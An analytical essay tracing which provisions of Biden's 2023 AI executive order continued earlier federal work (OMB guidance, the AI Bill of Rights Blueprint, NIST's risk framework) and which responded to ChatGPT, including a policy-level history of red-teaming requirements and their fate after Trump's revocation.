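According to the order, its minimum practices come from two earlier documents, the Blueprint and the AI RMF. Section 10.1(b)(iv) lists these practices as consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing discriminatory effects, telling people that AI is in use, monitoring systems after launch, and offering human review of adverse decisions. None of them is specific to chatbots or to very capable models. The most severe sanction, shutting a system down, had a precedent in Executive Order 13960's plans to fix or retire systems.

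The 2023 order did make the rules more binding. Under Executive Order 13960, agencies only had to "strive" to carry out their plans, as far as existing resources allowed, and the 2020 Act spoke of best practices rather than requirements. This softer approach had visibly failed by 2022, which gave officials a good reason to toughen it whether or not ChatGPT existed. That is an argument against labeling the minimum practices "extended", though someone who thinks compulsion is what matters could still use that label.

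It is harder to tell whether the requirement for chief AI officers continued earlier work or came from the concern about AI risk in 2023. Executive Order 13960 had asked only for "responsible official(s)", and the title appears neither there nor in the two Acts. Biden's order required one person with primary responsibility for AI at each agency. OMB then specified that at the largest agencies this person had to be a senior executive, and that the deputy secretary had to chair the governance board. The Department of Homeland Security named its chief AI officer on the day Biden signed the order, according to JD Supra. It is plausible that the post would not have ranked so high in each department without the attention AI received in 2023. But no document ties the post to that year's concern, and a "leadership vacuum" found in 2022 would explain it just as well.

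The generative AI provisions were much more clearly a response to new products, which federal staff could already open in a browser. Section 10.1(f) discouraged blanket bans on generative AI and gave OPM 180 days to write guidance for staff on using it at work. Section 10.1(b)(viii) called for recommendations from OMB on red-teaming such systems, preventing harmful outputs and labelling what they produce. There were no earlier federal rules on these subjects. One clause instead extended FedRAMP, an existing programme that approves the security of cloud services, by directing the General Services Administration to prioritise chat interfaces, coding tools and image generators.

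Section 10.2, on hiring, combined existing programmes with a new aim, a "national surge in AI talent". Executive Order 13960 had already created an AI track in the Presidential Innovation Fellows, which brings outside experts into government for a limited time, and the 2020 Act had required two-year and five-year forecasts of AI staffing. Biden set up a task force under the White House deputy chief of staff and told OPM to review within 60 days whether agencies needed authority to hire AI specialists directly, without the usual competitive procedure.

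The order links the hiring to 2023 by citing the need for people "to execute the initiatives in this order" and to help agencies use their enforcement powers against AI risks. The order thus created some of the demand that its hiring provisions were meant to meet, so "extended" is a safe label for them. The hiring target was a modest one. When OMB published M-24-10, Young promised at least 100 AI professionals by that summer, as FedScoop's *White House unveils AI governance policy focused on risks, transparency* reported.

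### From M-24-10 to its replacements

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set out the final rules. An agency first had to decide whether each of its AI uses affected people's rights or safety. OMB listed purposes that it presumed did so, and only the agency's chief AI officer could overrule that presumption, after a written risk assessment. For each use that affected rights or safety, the agency had to document the purpose, expected benefits, risks and data, and test the system in conditions close to those in which staff would use it. The agency could not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.

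Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the required safeguards or stop using the AI. They could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year, and a chief AI officer could waive a required practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work. The safeguards were to include letting travelers refuse facial recognition at airport security without losing their place in the queue.

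The compliance date fell seven weeks before Trump revoked the order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not affect what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 therefore stayed in place for the moment. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise the memorandum. OMB issued the replacements, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, on 3 April.

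The text of M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), keeps much of the earlier structure.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers and boards | Required | Kept |
| Inventories and compliance plans | Required | Kept |
| Uses under the strictest rules | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
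| Date to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Notifying people whom AI has affected badly | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Equity as a duty of chief AI officers | Included | Dropped |
| Agency AI strategies | Due in 365 days | Due in 180 days |
| Generative AI | Assess uses and set safeguards | Adopt a policy within 270 days |
| Orders whose principles agencies should follow | 13960, 14091 and 14110 | 13960 and 14179 |

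OMB also now requires impact assessments to include a cost analysis and the signature of the person who accepts the risk, but it exempted small pilot programmes from the minimum practices under certain conditions. M-25-22 continues the work on contracts that Congress began in 2022 and adds a preference for AI made in the United States.

The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* announced that the two memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" from those of the previous administration. Brookings saw continuity, and it is right about the structure. Agencies still have to name the same kind of officer, publish the same lists and switch off systems that fail the safeguards. The real changes are that OMB now gives faster adoption as the rules' main purpose and has removed equity.

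A provision's age did not determine whether it survived under Trump. OMB kept the chief AI officers that the order had introduced across the government, and it still addressed generative AI, saying every agency should have a policy on it. It dropped the requirement to notify people, although notice was one of the practices taken from the Blueprint of October 2022. It also stopped directing agencies to Executive Order 14091, Biden's racial equity order. Party politics predicts these choices better than whether a provision began before or after ChatGPT, so survival under Trump is weak evidence that a provision was old.

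The requirement to keep inventories of AI uses, the oldest of these mandates, has produced the clearest results. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses, about five times as many uses as in 2023, according to the Digital Government Hub (2026), which summarises a Brookings study. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, since many agencies had published no inventory in 2022. Under M-25-21, every high-impact use has needed documented safeguards or a waiver since April 2026. The statutory duty to keep inventories expires in early 2028 unless Congress renews it, while the periodic compliance plans under the 2020 Act continue until 2036.

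### Did the surge supply only the deadline?

The claim is close to the truth for OMB's guidance, though it may give the 2023 surge in concern about AI risk too much credit. The Advancing American AI Act required OMB to have a way of aligning AI contracts with the guidance by 23 December 2023, and OMB could hardly do that without writing the guidance first. Congress had thus given OMB a reason to produce a draft in 2023 even before the alarm began. For contracts, the order allowed 180 days after the guidance came out, which meant September 2024, nine months past the statutory deadline.

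The surge of concern about AI in 2023 likely did bring the guidance forward, though nobody can say by how much. OMB's advice on regulating private AI, due under Executive Order 13859, had come out about 16 months late. OMB then missed the 2020 Act's deadlines for both the draft and the final memorandum, and its own promised date of summer 2023 for a draft. But it met Biden's 150-day deadline, probably because the president's staff were paying close attention to AI, which they had done only since 2023. Another statutory deadline might not have been enough.

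The claim does not hold for provisions outside the guidance. Neither Act required OMB or anyone else to discourage bans on chatbots, write rules for staff who use them, or start a hiring drive to carry out a presidential order on AI. These additions were small compared with the rules Congress had already demanded, and they had little to do with concern about the risks of frontier AI. Most of them dealt with ordinary problems that employers face when staff start using tools like ChatGPT.

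## Civil rights, public benefits and workers

Sections 6, 7 and 8 of the order deal with AI that police forces, benefit offices, landlords, lenders, hospitals and employers use on other people. No AI statute required most of this work, so these sections have no equivalent of OMB's overdue memorandum. Their precursors are a nonbinding White House paper, presidential orders on race and policing, and promises agencies made in October 2022. The three sections mention generative AI only once, in a clause on health care, and never mention dual-use foundation models.

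### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, spent more than a year on the Blueprint. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked there from May 2021 to August 2022, described it as the work of a whole team in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). In October 2021, OSTP's director and Alondra Nelson, then its deputy director, announced the project in an op-ed. They wanted people to know when AI influenced a decision about their civil rights, and to have recourse if it harmed them. They also suggested that the government could refuse to buy products that did not respect these rights, or require its contractors to respect them.

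Progress then slowed. OSTP held six listening sessions and took public comments. In April 2022 Nelson said the document would appear in May, but it did not. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, appealed twice for the document to move forward, according to its *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The group was still collecting signatures for the second appeal when the White House released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022.

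The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* sets out five principles:

- safe and effective systems, which developers test before use and keep monitoring afterwards;
- protection from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified worse treatment of people because of race, sex, disability or another trait that the law protects;
- data privacy, including limits on surveillance at work, at school and in housing;
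- notice that an automated system is in use, and an explanation of how it reached its result;
- human alternatives, so that people can opt out where appropriate and appeal to a person.

The principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Even a simple scoring formula that denies someone food aid would count, though it would fall far below the order's compute threshold.

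The Blueprint was not binding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* states that the Blueprint "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and does not limit lawful policing or intelligence work. It adds that notifying people that an automated system is in use may be inappropriate where police need to protect their sources and methods.

Agencies seem to have treated the Blueprint as advisory. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint*, searched the public records of 15 federal departments a year after the Blueprint's release and found that only five had mentioned it by name. Twelve had done work that fitted at least one of its principles, but much of that work had earlier origins. The Treasury, for example, appointed a responsible AI official in December 2022 to comply with Executive Order 13960. Lage and colleagues thought that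 direct presidential orders and public concern after ChatGPT had probably influenced departments more than the Blueprint had. They conducted no interviews, and officials who follow an advisory paper have no reason to cite it, so the study may understate the Blueprint's influence.

The Blueprint is therefore good evidence that an idea existed before ChatGPT, but not that anyone was acting on it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), published the same day, is a better guide to actual work because its list of commitments names agencies and tasks.

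### The equity orders and the dating problem

Biden signed Executive Order 13985 on his first day in office, in January 2021, directing the federal government to advance equity for communities it had long underserved. OSTP presented the Blueprint as a way of carrying out that policy.

*Executive Order 14091* (2023), signed on 16 February, strengthened the earlier order and extended it to AI. Agencies that designed, developed, bought or used AI had to do so "in a manner that advances equity". They also had to consider opportunities to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination and to consult their civil rights offices on decisions about AI.

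Section 7 of the AI order twice cites Executive Order 14091, on equity. Biden signed that order eleven weeks after ChatGPT came out, but its content continues earlier work. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination repeats the Blueprint's almost word for word, with small additions such as limited English proficiency. It does not mention chatbots or generative AI, and most of it concerns matters far from technology, such as equity plans and contracts for small businesses. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause came a month after it was signed.

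Executive Order 14091 added an AI clause to a two-year-old programme. Data & Society's *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI* (2023) traced the order to the one of January 2021, while EPIC's *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity* (2023) stressed that its duties on AI were new. Nothing in the order's text suggests that ChatGPT prompted the duty to consult civil rights offices, although that duty has no clear counterpart in the Blueprint's principles. Provisions that rest on Executive Order 14091 therefore belong with those that continued earlier work.

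### Policing and the courts

Section 7's clearest precursor is Executive Order 14074, a policing order that Biden signed on 25 May 2022. It deals mostly with matters such as chokeholds and no-knock entries, but Section 13 concerns technology. It gave the Attorney General 180 days to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study of facial recognition, other biometric tools and predictive algorithms. The Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and OSTP's director then had to lead a review and publish best practices within 18 months. Another section required a report on whether PATTERN, the federal prisons' tool for estimating a prisoner's risk of reoffending, had a disparate impact.

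Section 7.1(b) of the AI order continued work begun under the 2022 policing order, which it cites by paragraph number. It gave the Attorney General 365 days to report on AI in criminal justice and to recommend safeguards that addressed the concerns listed in Section 13 of the earlier order. That order's 18-month review was due on 25 November 2023, less than four weeks after Biden signed the AI order, so officials should already have been well into it. Biden did widen the subject to sentencing, bail, parole and prison management, but those are familiar uses of statistical tools, and nothing links their inclusion to the events of 2023.

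Section 7.1(a) gave the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division 90 days to bring together the heads of federal civil rights offices to discuss discrimination by automated systems. The division had already addressed that subject in a joint statement on 25 April 2023 with the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The four agencies warned about automated decisions on credit, housing and jobs and stressed that existing law already covered them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023). In a CFPB release (2023), the EEOC's chair, Charlotte Burrows, promised to use enforcement powers where necessary.

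In their joint statement, the four agencies restated legal positions they already held. The EEOC and the Justice Department had published guidance on hiring algorithms and disability in May 2022. By October of that year, the CFPB had confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex algorithm made the decision. The statement came out during the 2023 surge in concern about AI, and ChatGPT may help to explain why the agencies chose that spring to speak together.

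### Benefits, housing, credit and hiring

Section 7.2(a) nearly copies language from Executive Order 14091. Both orders direct agencies to use their civil rights offices against discrimination and to consider consulting those offices on the "design, development, acquisition, and use" of AI. Section 7.2(a) covers only federal programmes and benefits, and it exempts agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers.

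States and localities run many federally funded benefit programmes, and some use algorithms to decide who qualifies. Section 7.2(b) gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) 180 days to publish a plan for such systems, and the Department of Agriculture the same time to issue guidance. The HHS plan was to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The notice and appeal measures come straight from the Blueprint's principles on notice and human alternatives. The White House had mentioned wrongful denials of benefits as a problem in October 2022, but its list of commitments included no task on state benefit systems. The order assigned that work to specific agencies and set deadlines. A reader who counts only earlier agency work as continuity, and not earlier policy, could reasonably call the provision new.

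In October 2022, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) said it would issue guidance on tenant-screening algorithms that might violate the Fair Housing Act. Section 7.3(c) of the order gave HUD 180 days to issue additional guidance on that subject and on the advertising of housing and credit on digital platforms. The federal government had also acted on housing advertising before the order. Lage and colleagues note that the Justice Department sued Meta over algorithmic bias in housing advertisements and settled the case in June 2022.

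Section 7.3(c) required the housing secretary to issue the guidance but only "encouraged" the director of the CFPB, an independent agency, to do so. Section 7.3(b) likewise only encouraged the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring the firms they regulate to check lending models and automated property valuations for bias. Mortgage regulators were already planning a non-discrimination standard for automated valuations in 2022.

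Section 7.3(a) gave the Department of Labor 365 days to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. Labor and the EEOC had begun a joint project on recruitment, including automated systems, before ChatGPT was released. The provision also resembles the 2021 op-ed's idea of using federal contracts as leverage, although it called for guidance rather than a new rule.

### Patients, passengers and pupils

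Health care has the longest record of federal work on AI of any subject in Section 8. HHS created an office for a chief AI officer in December 2020, almost three years before Biden's order required every agency to have such an officer. It published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a handbook on trustworthy AI that September. By October 2022 it had proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms used in clinical decisions.

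Section 8(b)(iii), on helping providers to comply with anti-discrimination law, continues this work. The HHS task force in Section 8(b)(i) extended earlier work. Most of its agenda, such as monitoring tools in real use and testing them on different groups of patients, would have fitted the 2021 strategy, but the order added generative AI. Section 8(b)(iv) required a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI, in partnership with existing patient safety organisations. The section cites no earlier work on AI errors, so the programme is probably new. The strategy for regulating AI in drug development may also be new. HHS had to consider the risks identified under Section 4 when writing that strategy, which is the only direct link between these health provisions and the order's security measures.

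The education provision more clearly continued earlier work. In October 2022 the Department of Education promised recommendations on AI in teaching by early 2023, and it published them that May. Section 8(d) gave the department a year to produce a toolkit for putting them into practice. The origin of the transport provision is less clear. Section 8(c) assigned questions about AI to an existing council and existing advisory committees, but Lage and colleagues found that the Department of Transportation had used AI to improve safety without doing much to govern AI itself.

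| Provision | Main precursor | Instruction | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice report, 7.1(b) | Executive Order 14074 | Attorney General, 365 days | Continued |
| Civil rights offices, 7.2(a) | Executive Order 14091 and the policy behind it | All agencies, no deadline | Continued |
| State benefit systems, 7.2(b) | Blueprint | HHS and Agriculture, 180 days | Continued, in principle only |
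| Contractors' hiring, 7.3(a) | Labor and EEOC project | Labor, 365 days | Continued |
| Lending and valuation, 7.3(b) | Planned mortgage rule | Two independent agencies encouraged | Continued |
| Tenant screening, 7.3(c) | HUD's promise of October 2022 | HUD, 180 days; CFPB encouraged | Continued |
| Health task force, 8(b)(i) | HHS strategy of 2021 | HHS, 90 days | Extended |
| Clinical errors, 8(b)(iv) | None on AI | HHS, 365 days | Probably new |
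| Schools toolkit, 8(d) | Education's promise of October 2022 | Education, 365 days | Continued |

### Workers

Section 6 of the order, "Supporting Workers", addresses worries about how employers treat staff they monitor or manage with AI, and about AI taking people's jobs.

Section 6(b) of the order, on workers, continued Biden's existing labour policy. On the day the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was released in October 2022, the Department of Labor published a guide to what it meant for workers and said it was stepping up enforcement of surveillance reporting rules to protect union organising. Section 6(b) gave the department 180 days to write principles for employers on matters including job quality and workers' data. It also told the department, without setting a deadline, to issue guidance that people whose work AI monitors or assists must still be paid for all their hours, as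 the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 already required.

The order's provisions on job loss have less clear precedent. The October 2022 commitments on workers covered surveillance, disability and hiring, but not job loss. Section 6(a) of the order required two reports within 180 days. The Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Department of Labor had to assess whether unemployment insurance, training schemes and other current or former programmes could help people who lost work to AI.

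Fear of job loss in 2023 explains Section 6(a) better than the administration's labour policy does. At the March Senate hearing where Matheny testified, the chairman, Gary Peters, mentioned ChatGPT, biased decisions and the replacement of human workers in his opening statement. In August, civil rights groups listed jobs among the things they wanted the order to protect. The evidence is only moderate, because Section 6(a) covers displacement by AI "and other technological advancements", and politicians worried about automation long before chatbots. Labour policy explains most of Section 6(b), though the principles for employers also had to cover displacement. Section 6(c), which told the National Science Foundation to support AI training through existing programmes, can be explained without either labour policy or fear of job loss.

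### Did frontier risk crowd these harms out?

Civil rights groups did not assume the order would cover these issues. The White House had announced it in July 2023 alongside safety commitments from AI companies, and the groups responded with a series of appeals. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, sent in August, urged Biden to focus on current and potential harms to people's rights, jobs and access to services. Its signatories included the NAACP, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They wanted the Blueprint to bind every federal agency, contractor and grant recipient, and agencies to stop using systems that violated its principles.

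Upturn (2023), a group that works on technology and justice, wanted agencies to encourage or require companies to gather demographic data so that the companies could test their algorithms for discrimination. By 5 September more than 60 organisations had joined the call for a binding Blueprint, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023). Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) had earlier reported that industry groups were at odds over the idea. In October Senator Ed Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and other members of Congress wrote that adopting the Blueprint would show that rights would not "take a back seat in the AI era".

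The groups got part of what they asked for. Federal agencies had to follow OMB's minimum practices, which drew partly on the Blueprint. Nelson, by then at the Center for American Progress, said the administration had turned the blueprint "into a foundation". Contractors and state benefit offices got guidance. Companies that sell or use algorithms got no new duty to test them for bias, but developers of the largest models had to report their safety tests to the government.

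That contrast is the best evidence for crowding out, but differences in Biden's legal authority explain much of it. He could invoke the Defense Production Act for the largest models, while independent agencies held many of the powers over lenders and advertisers. But some of the softest wording was in instructions to departments that Biden did control. The Attorney General, for example, had only to "consider" giving state prosecutors guidance on AI discrimination.

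There is also a good case that the surge in concern about AI helped advance the civil rights agenda. On 21 November 2022, nine days before ChatGPT's release, Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* listed educational access, worker surveillance and most police uses of AI as neglected subjects. A year later, the order set tasks with deadlines on schools, workplace monitoring and policing. The March hearing shows how this could happen. Senators came to hear about ChatGPT, and the panel included both the head of RAND and Venkatasubramanian, who had spent years working on discrimination and had helped write the Blueprint.

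The Conversation's *Biden's executive order puts civil rights in the middle of the AI* went further and argued that the order had incorporated the Blueprint's vision. That is a fair description of what the order did within the federal government, but it overstates what the order did about private companies. On balance, the surge of concern about AI risk helped this agenda in 2023. It supplied little of the content, but it gave officials an executive order to act through and a set of deadlines, after a year in which the Blueprint had achieved little on its own.

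### After the revocation

On 20 January 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked the AI order, the two equity orders and the policing order. Almost every deadline in Sections 6 to 8 had passed by then, though the HHS task force's strategic plan could have been due as late as 27 January. The revocation ended the instructions behind the health, school and worker provisions but, as with M-24-10, did not itself withdraw published documents. On 23 January, Trump issued Executive Order 14179 (reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), which told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

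The EEOC and the Department of Labor have withdrawn their guidance on AI and discrimination, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The reversal went beyond the order, because Sections 6 to 8 had given the EEOC no task by name and the agency had been working on hiring algorithms since at least 2022.

Work on policing lasted slightly longer. The policing order called for a review of biometric tools by November 2023. The review came out in December 2024, weeks before Trump took office, and included best practices for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Will change in the White House sound a different tune*. States can still act on such advice. Trump's December 2025 order against certain state AI laws leaves states free to regulate their own use of AI, including by police, according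 to the Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy*. The same exception should cover the state benefit systems that Section 7.2(b) addressed.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation also points out that a 2026 presidential order on advanced AI covers national security, cybersecurity and innovation without mentioning civil rights. Security has displaced civil rights in federal AI policy, as campaigners feared in 2023, though the cause was a change of president. The foundation's claim that harms to Black Americans now lack "a federal check" goes too far, because the Fair Housing Act and the other anti-discrimination statutes that Biden's order cited remain law. But agencies have stopped explaining how those statutes apply to hiring algorithms, so job applicants who suspect bias have less official guidance.

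## Standards, safety testing and red-teaming

Section 4.1 told NIST to write guidance on how to build and test AI safely. Congress had given NIST similar work almost three years earlier, so this part of the order had a firmer legal basis than the civil rights provisions. But Congress had AI in general in mind, while much of Section 4.1 concerns the most capable models. The earlier work therefore accounts for the order's general language on standards, but for much less of its red-teaming requirements.

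### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST was already working on AI when Congress gave it a specific task in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defence bill. It had published a plan for federal work on AI standards in August 2019, following Trump's order of that February, and *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, describes the institute as already very active.

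The Act's text, in the US Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), required NIST to develop a voluntary framework with methods for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. NIST also had to define common terms such as safety and robustness, and could not prescribe particular products. Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work for 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, though an authorisation only sets a ceiling on money that Congress might later provide.

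NIST asked for public comments on its planned AI risk management framework in the summer of 2021, held a workshop in October, and released a concept paper in December that set early 2023 as the target for version 1.0. The first full draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), came out on 17 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and gave January 2023 as the publication date. A second draft followed in August. NIST kept to its schedule and published the final text on 26 January 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023).

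NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions. A hospital that wants software to predict which patients will deteriorate could apply them like this:

- **Govern:** decide who answers for the software, and train the staff who will use it.
- **Map:** work out what the software is for, which patients it affects and how it could harm them.
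- **Measure:** test its accuracy, security and fairness, before use and regularly afterwards.
- **Manage:** decide whether to go ahead, fix what the tests found, and be ready to switch the software off.

The functions break down into 72 recommended outcomes. NIST set no pass mark for any of them, because it left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

NIST's framework has little on general-purpose models. It lists "generative models" as one example of a technique, between classifiers and recommenders. An appendix notes that the failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict than those of ordinary software, and that earlier guidance could not deal with the risks of generative AI. NIST also mentioned large language models as a possible subject for a profile, an idea similar to the generative AI companion that Biden requested in October. But NIST could have added that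 sentence in the eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence that the idea predated ChatGPT.

NIST's framework advised developers to stop work safely where "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage the risks. The advice isn't binding, but in this respect the framework was tougher than the order, whose reporting requirement in Section 4.2 doesn't mention stopping work.

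Section 4.3 of the order came closest to making the AI RMF compulsory. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Other officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Any resulting rules would have applied to infrastructure operators, so a company could have trained and released a chatbot without being subject to them.

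### How red-teaming became federal policy

The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which American military planners had some of their own people play the Soviets. Computer-security specialists adopted the method, and companies now routinely pay people to break into their networks and report how they did it.

Language models led testers to look for dangerous answers as well as faults in software and procedures. Someone who breaks into a bank's network has found such a fault, but a chatbot may explain how to make a poison even when its code has no fault.

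AI companies were red-teaming their models before ChatGPT. Anthropic published research in August 2022 in which crowdworkers tried to draw harmful answers from its models. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how, by July, the company had moved on to testing for abilities that matter for national security.

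The federal government had no comparable programme. The 2020 Act allowed NIST to support research on safety benchmarks and on whether AI systems can withstand "adversarial attacks". Research on such attacks helps protect an AI system from attackers, whereas the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is mostly about what attackers could do with the system. The AI RMF recommends testing and independent assessors but does not mention red-teaming.

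On 4 May 2023, the day Harris met the heads of the AI companies, the White House announced that seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would open their models to public testing that August at DEF CON in Las Vegas. The conference's AI Village, which dates to 2018 according to the AI security company Robust Intelligence (2023), hosted the event. NIST (2023), which describes DEF CON as the largest and longest-running hacking conference, planned to support the event through its new working group on generative AI.

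Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models, according to the organisers' findings in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives a total of 164,208 messages, slightly below the figure in its headline, across 17,469 conversations. The 21 challenges covered bias, misinformation and security flaws. Staff of Google and Cohere, which both make language models, helped write the findings as individuals and described the analysis as independent.

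In a White House post, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the red-teaming exercise the first public event of its kind. The exercise was clearly a response to chatbots, but its stated purpose, quoted in *White House Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI*, was to see how well the models matched the Blueprint and the AI RMF. Red-teaming therefore entered federal policy as a new way to check products against principles the government already had, and only part of the exercise concerned catastrophe.

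### The July commitments beside the order

The emphasis shifted eleven weeks later, when seven companies made their voluntary commitments. These commitments, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, applied only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model released by then, whereas people at DEF CON tested existing models. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models was notable in a White House announcement.

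| What companies promised in July 2023 | What the order did about it | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team new models, with inside and outside testers | Told NIST to write guidelines | Report results |
| Share information on risks with each other and with governments | Set up reports to the government | Report training plans, test results and safety measures |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Asked what protection was in place | Report security measures |
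| Reward outsiders who find flaws | No matching rule for developers | None |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | Told agencies to study labelling and write guidance | None |
| Publish models' abilities and limits | Had developers report to officials, not the public | None |
| Research bias, privacy and other social risks | Gave agencies related tasks | None |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Gave agencies related tasks | None |

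Wherever the order turned a company's promise into a duty, it required the company to report information to the government. In July, for example, companies had promised to protect their model weights. The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring companies to describe that protection. This reporting requirement did not oblige a company to improve poor protection.

The order also narrowed the subjects of red-teaming, which in the commitments had included bias and discrimination. Section 3(d) of the order keeps "harmful or discriminatory outputs" in its definition of red-teaming, but until NIST's guidance was ready, companies had to report test results on only four subjects, which included biological weapons and self-replication but not bias. Concern about frontier risk explains that selection much better than the older work on civil rights does.

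### What developers had to do

Two clauses of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, deal with red-teaming by developers. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines "to enable developers of AI" to conduct red-teaming tests, especially developers of dual-use foundation models. It excluded AI used in national security systems and required nothing of companies.

Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Secretary require companies to report how their dual-use foundation models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, along with any steps they had taken to meet safety objectives. Until NIST produced that guidance, companies had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use, find and exploit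 software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or self-replicate or propagate.

The order required companies to report the results of any tests they ran, but it did not require them to run tests. If a company trained a model above the compute threshold in early 2024 and found that it was good at breaking into computer networks, it had to tell the Commerce Department and describe whatever it had done about the problem. It could still have released the model the next day. A company that had run no tests would have had to report only the training and its security measures.

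The permanent version of the duty probably did not require companies to test their models. The clause requires only "information, reports, or records", and an order meant to make companies run expensive experiments would probably have said so explicitly. The Commerce Department might still have tried to build a testing requirement on the wording, since a company cannot report how a model did in tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" unless somebody has run such tests. The order also did not set a pass mark or a waiting period between the report and the release.

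The order required companies to report red-teaming results "on an ongoing basis", with no deadline tied to release, and no clause required them to perform the tests. Some accounts describe a stricter rule, including ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, which wrongly states that companies had to perform the tests and report the results before rolling out their systems.

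People can easily misread the order as requiring companies to test AI systems before release, because companies had promised the White House in July that they would, and Biden said at the signing that they would have to prove their systems safe. Section 2(a) of the order also calls for ways to test AI systems "before they are put to use", but that is a principle for federal agencies to follow. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies making the July promise had not said how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or whether outsiders would test the final version rather than an earlier one.

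### The Energy Department's evaluation tools

Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models, and to build them as far as funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, so that they would remain useful as models improved. The department also had to develop guardrails against these dangers.

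The Department of Energy was a natural choice because its laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Few people can tell whether a chatbot's explanation of how to build a nuclear bomb is right, and even fewer may legally discuss the correct answer. The laboratories employ such people and have classified computers for them to use. They also already had facilities called testbeds, but Argonne National Laboratory's AI Testbed, open to outside researchers by 2022, was for trying out new kinds of computers built for AI, not for checking models for knowledge of weapons.

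The order twice directs the Department of Energy to use "existing solutions", which is some evidence of continuity. It does not identify them, and secrecy makes it hard to establish what the weapons laboratories were already doing with language models. On this evidence, "extended" is the best label, because the order applied decades-old expertise to AI. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing one of Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, with Anthropic's agreement.

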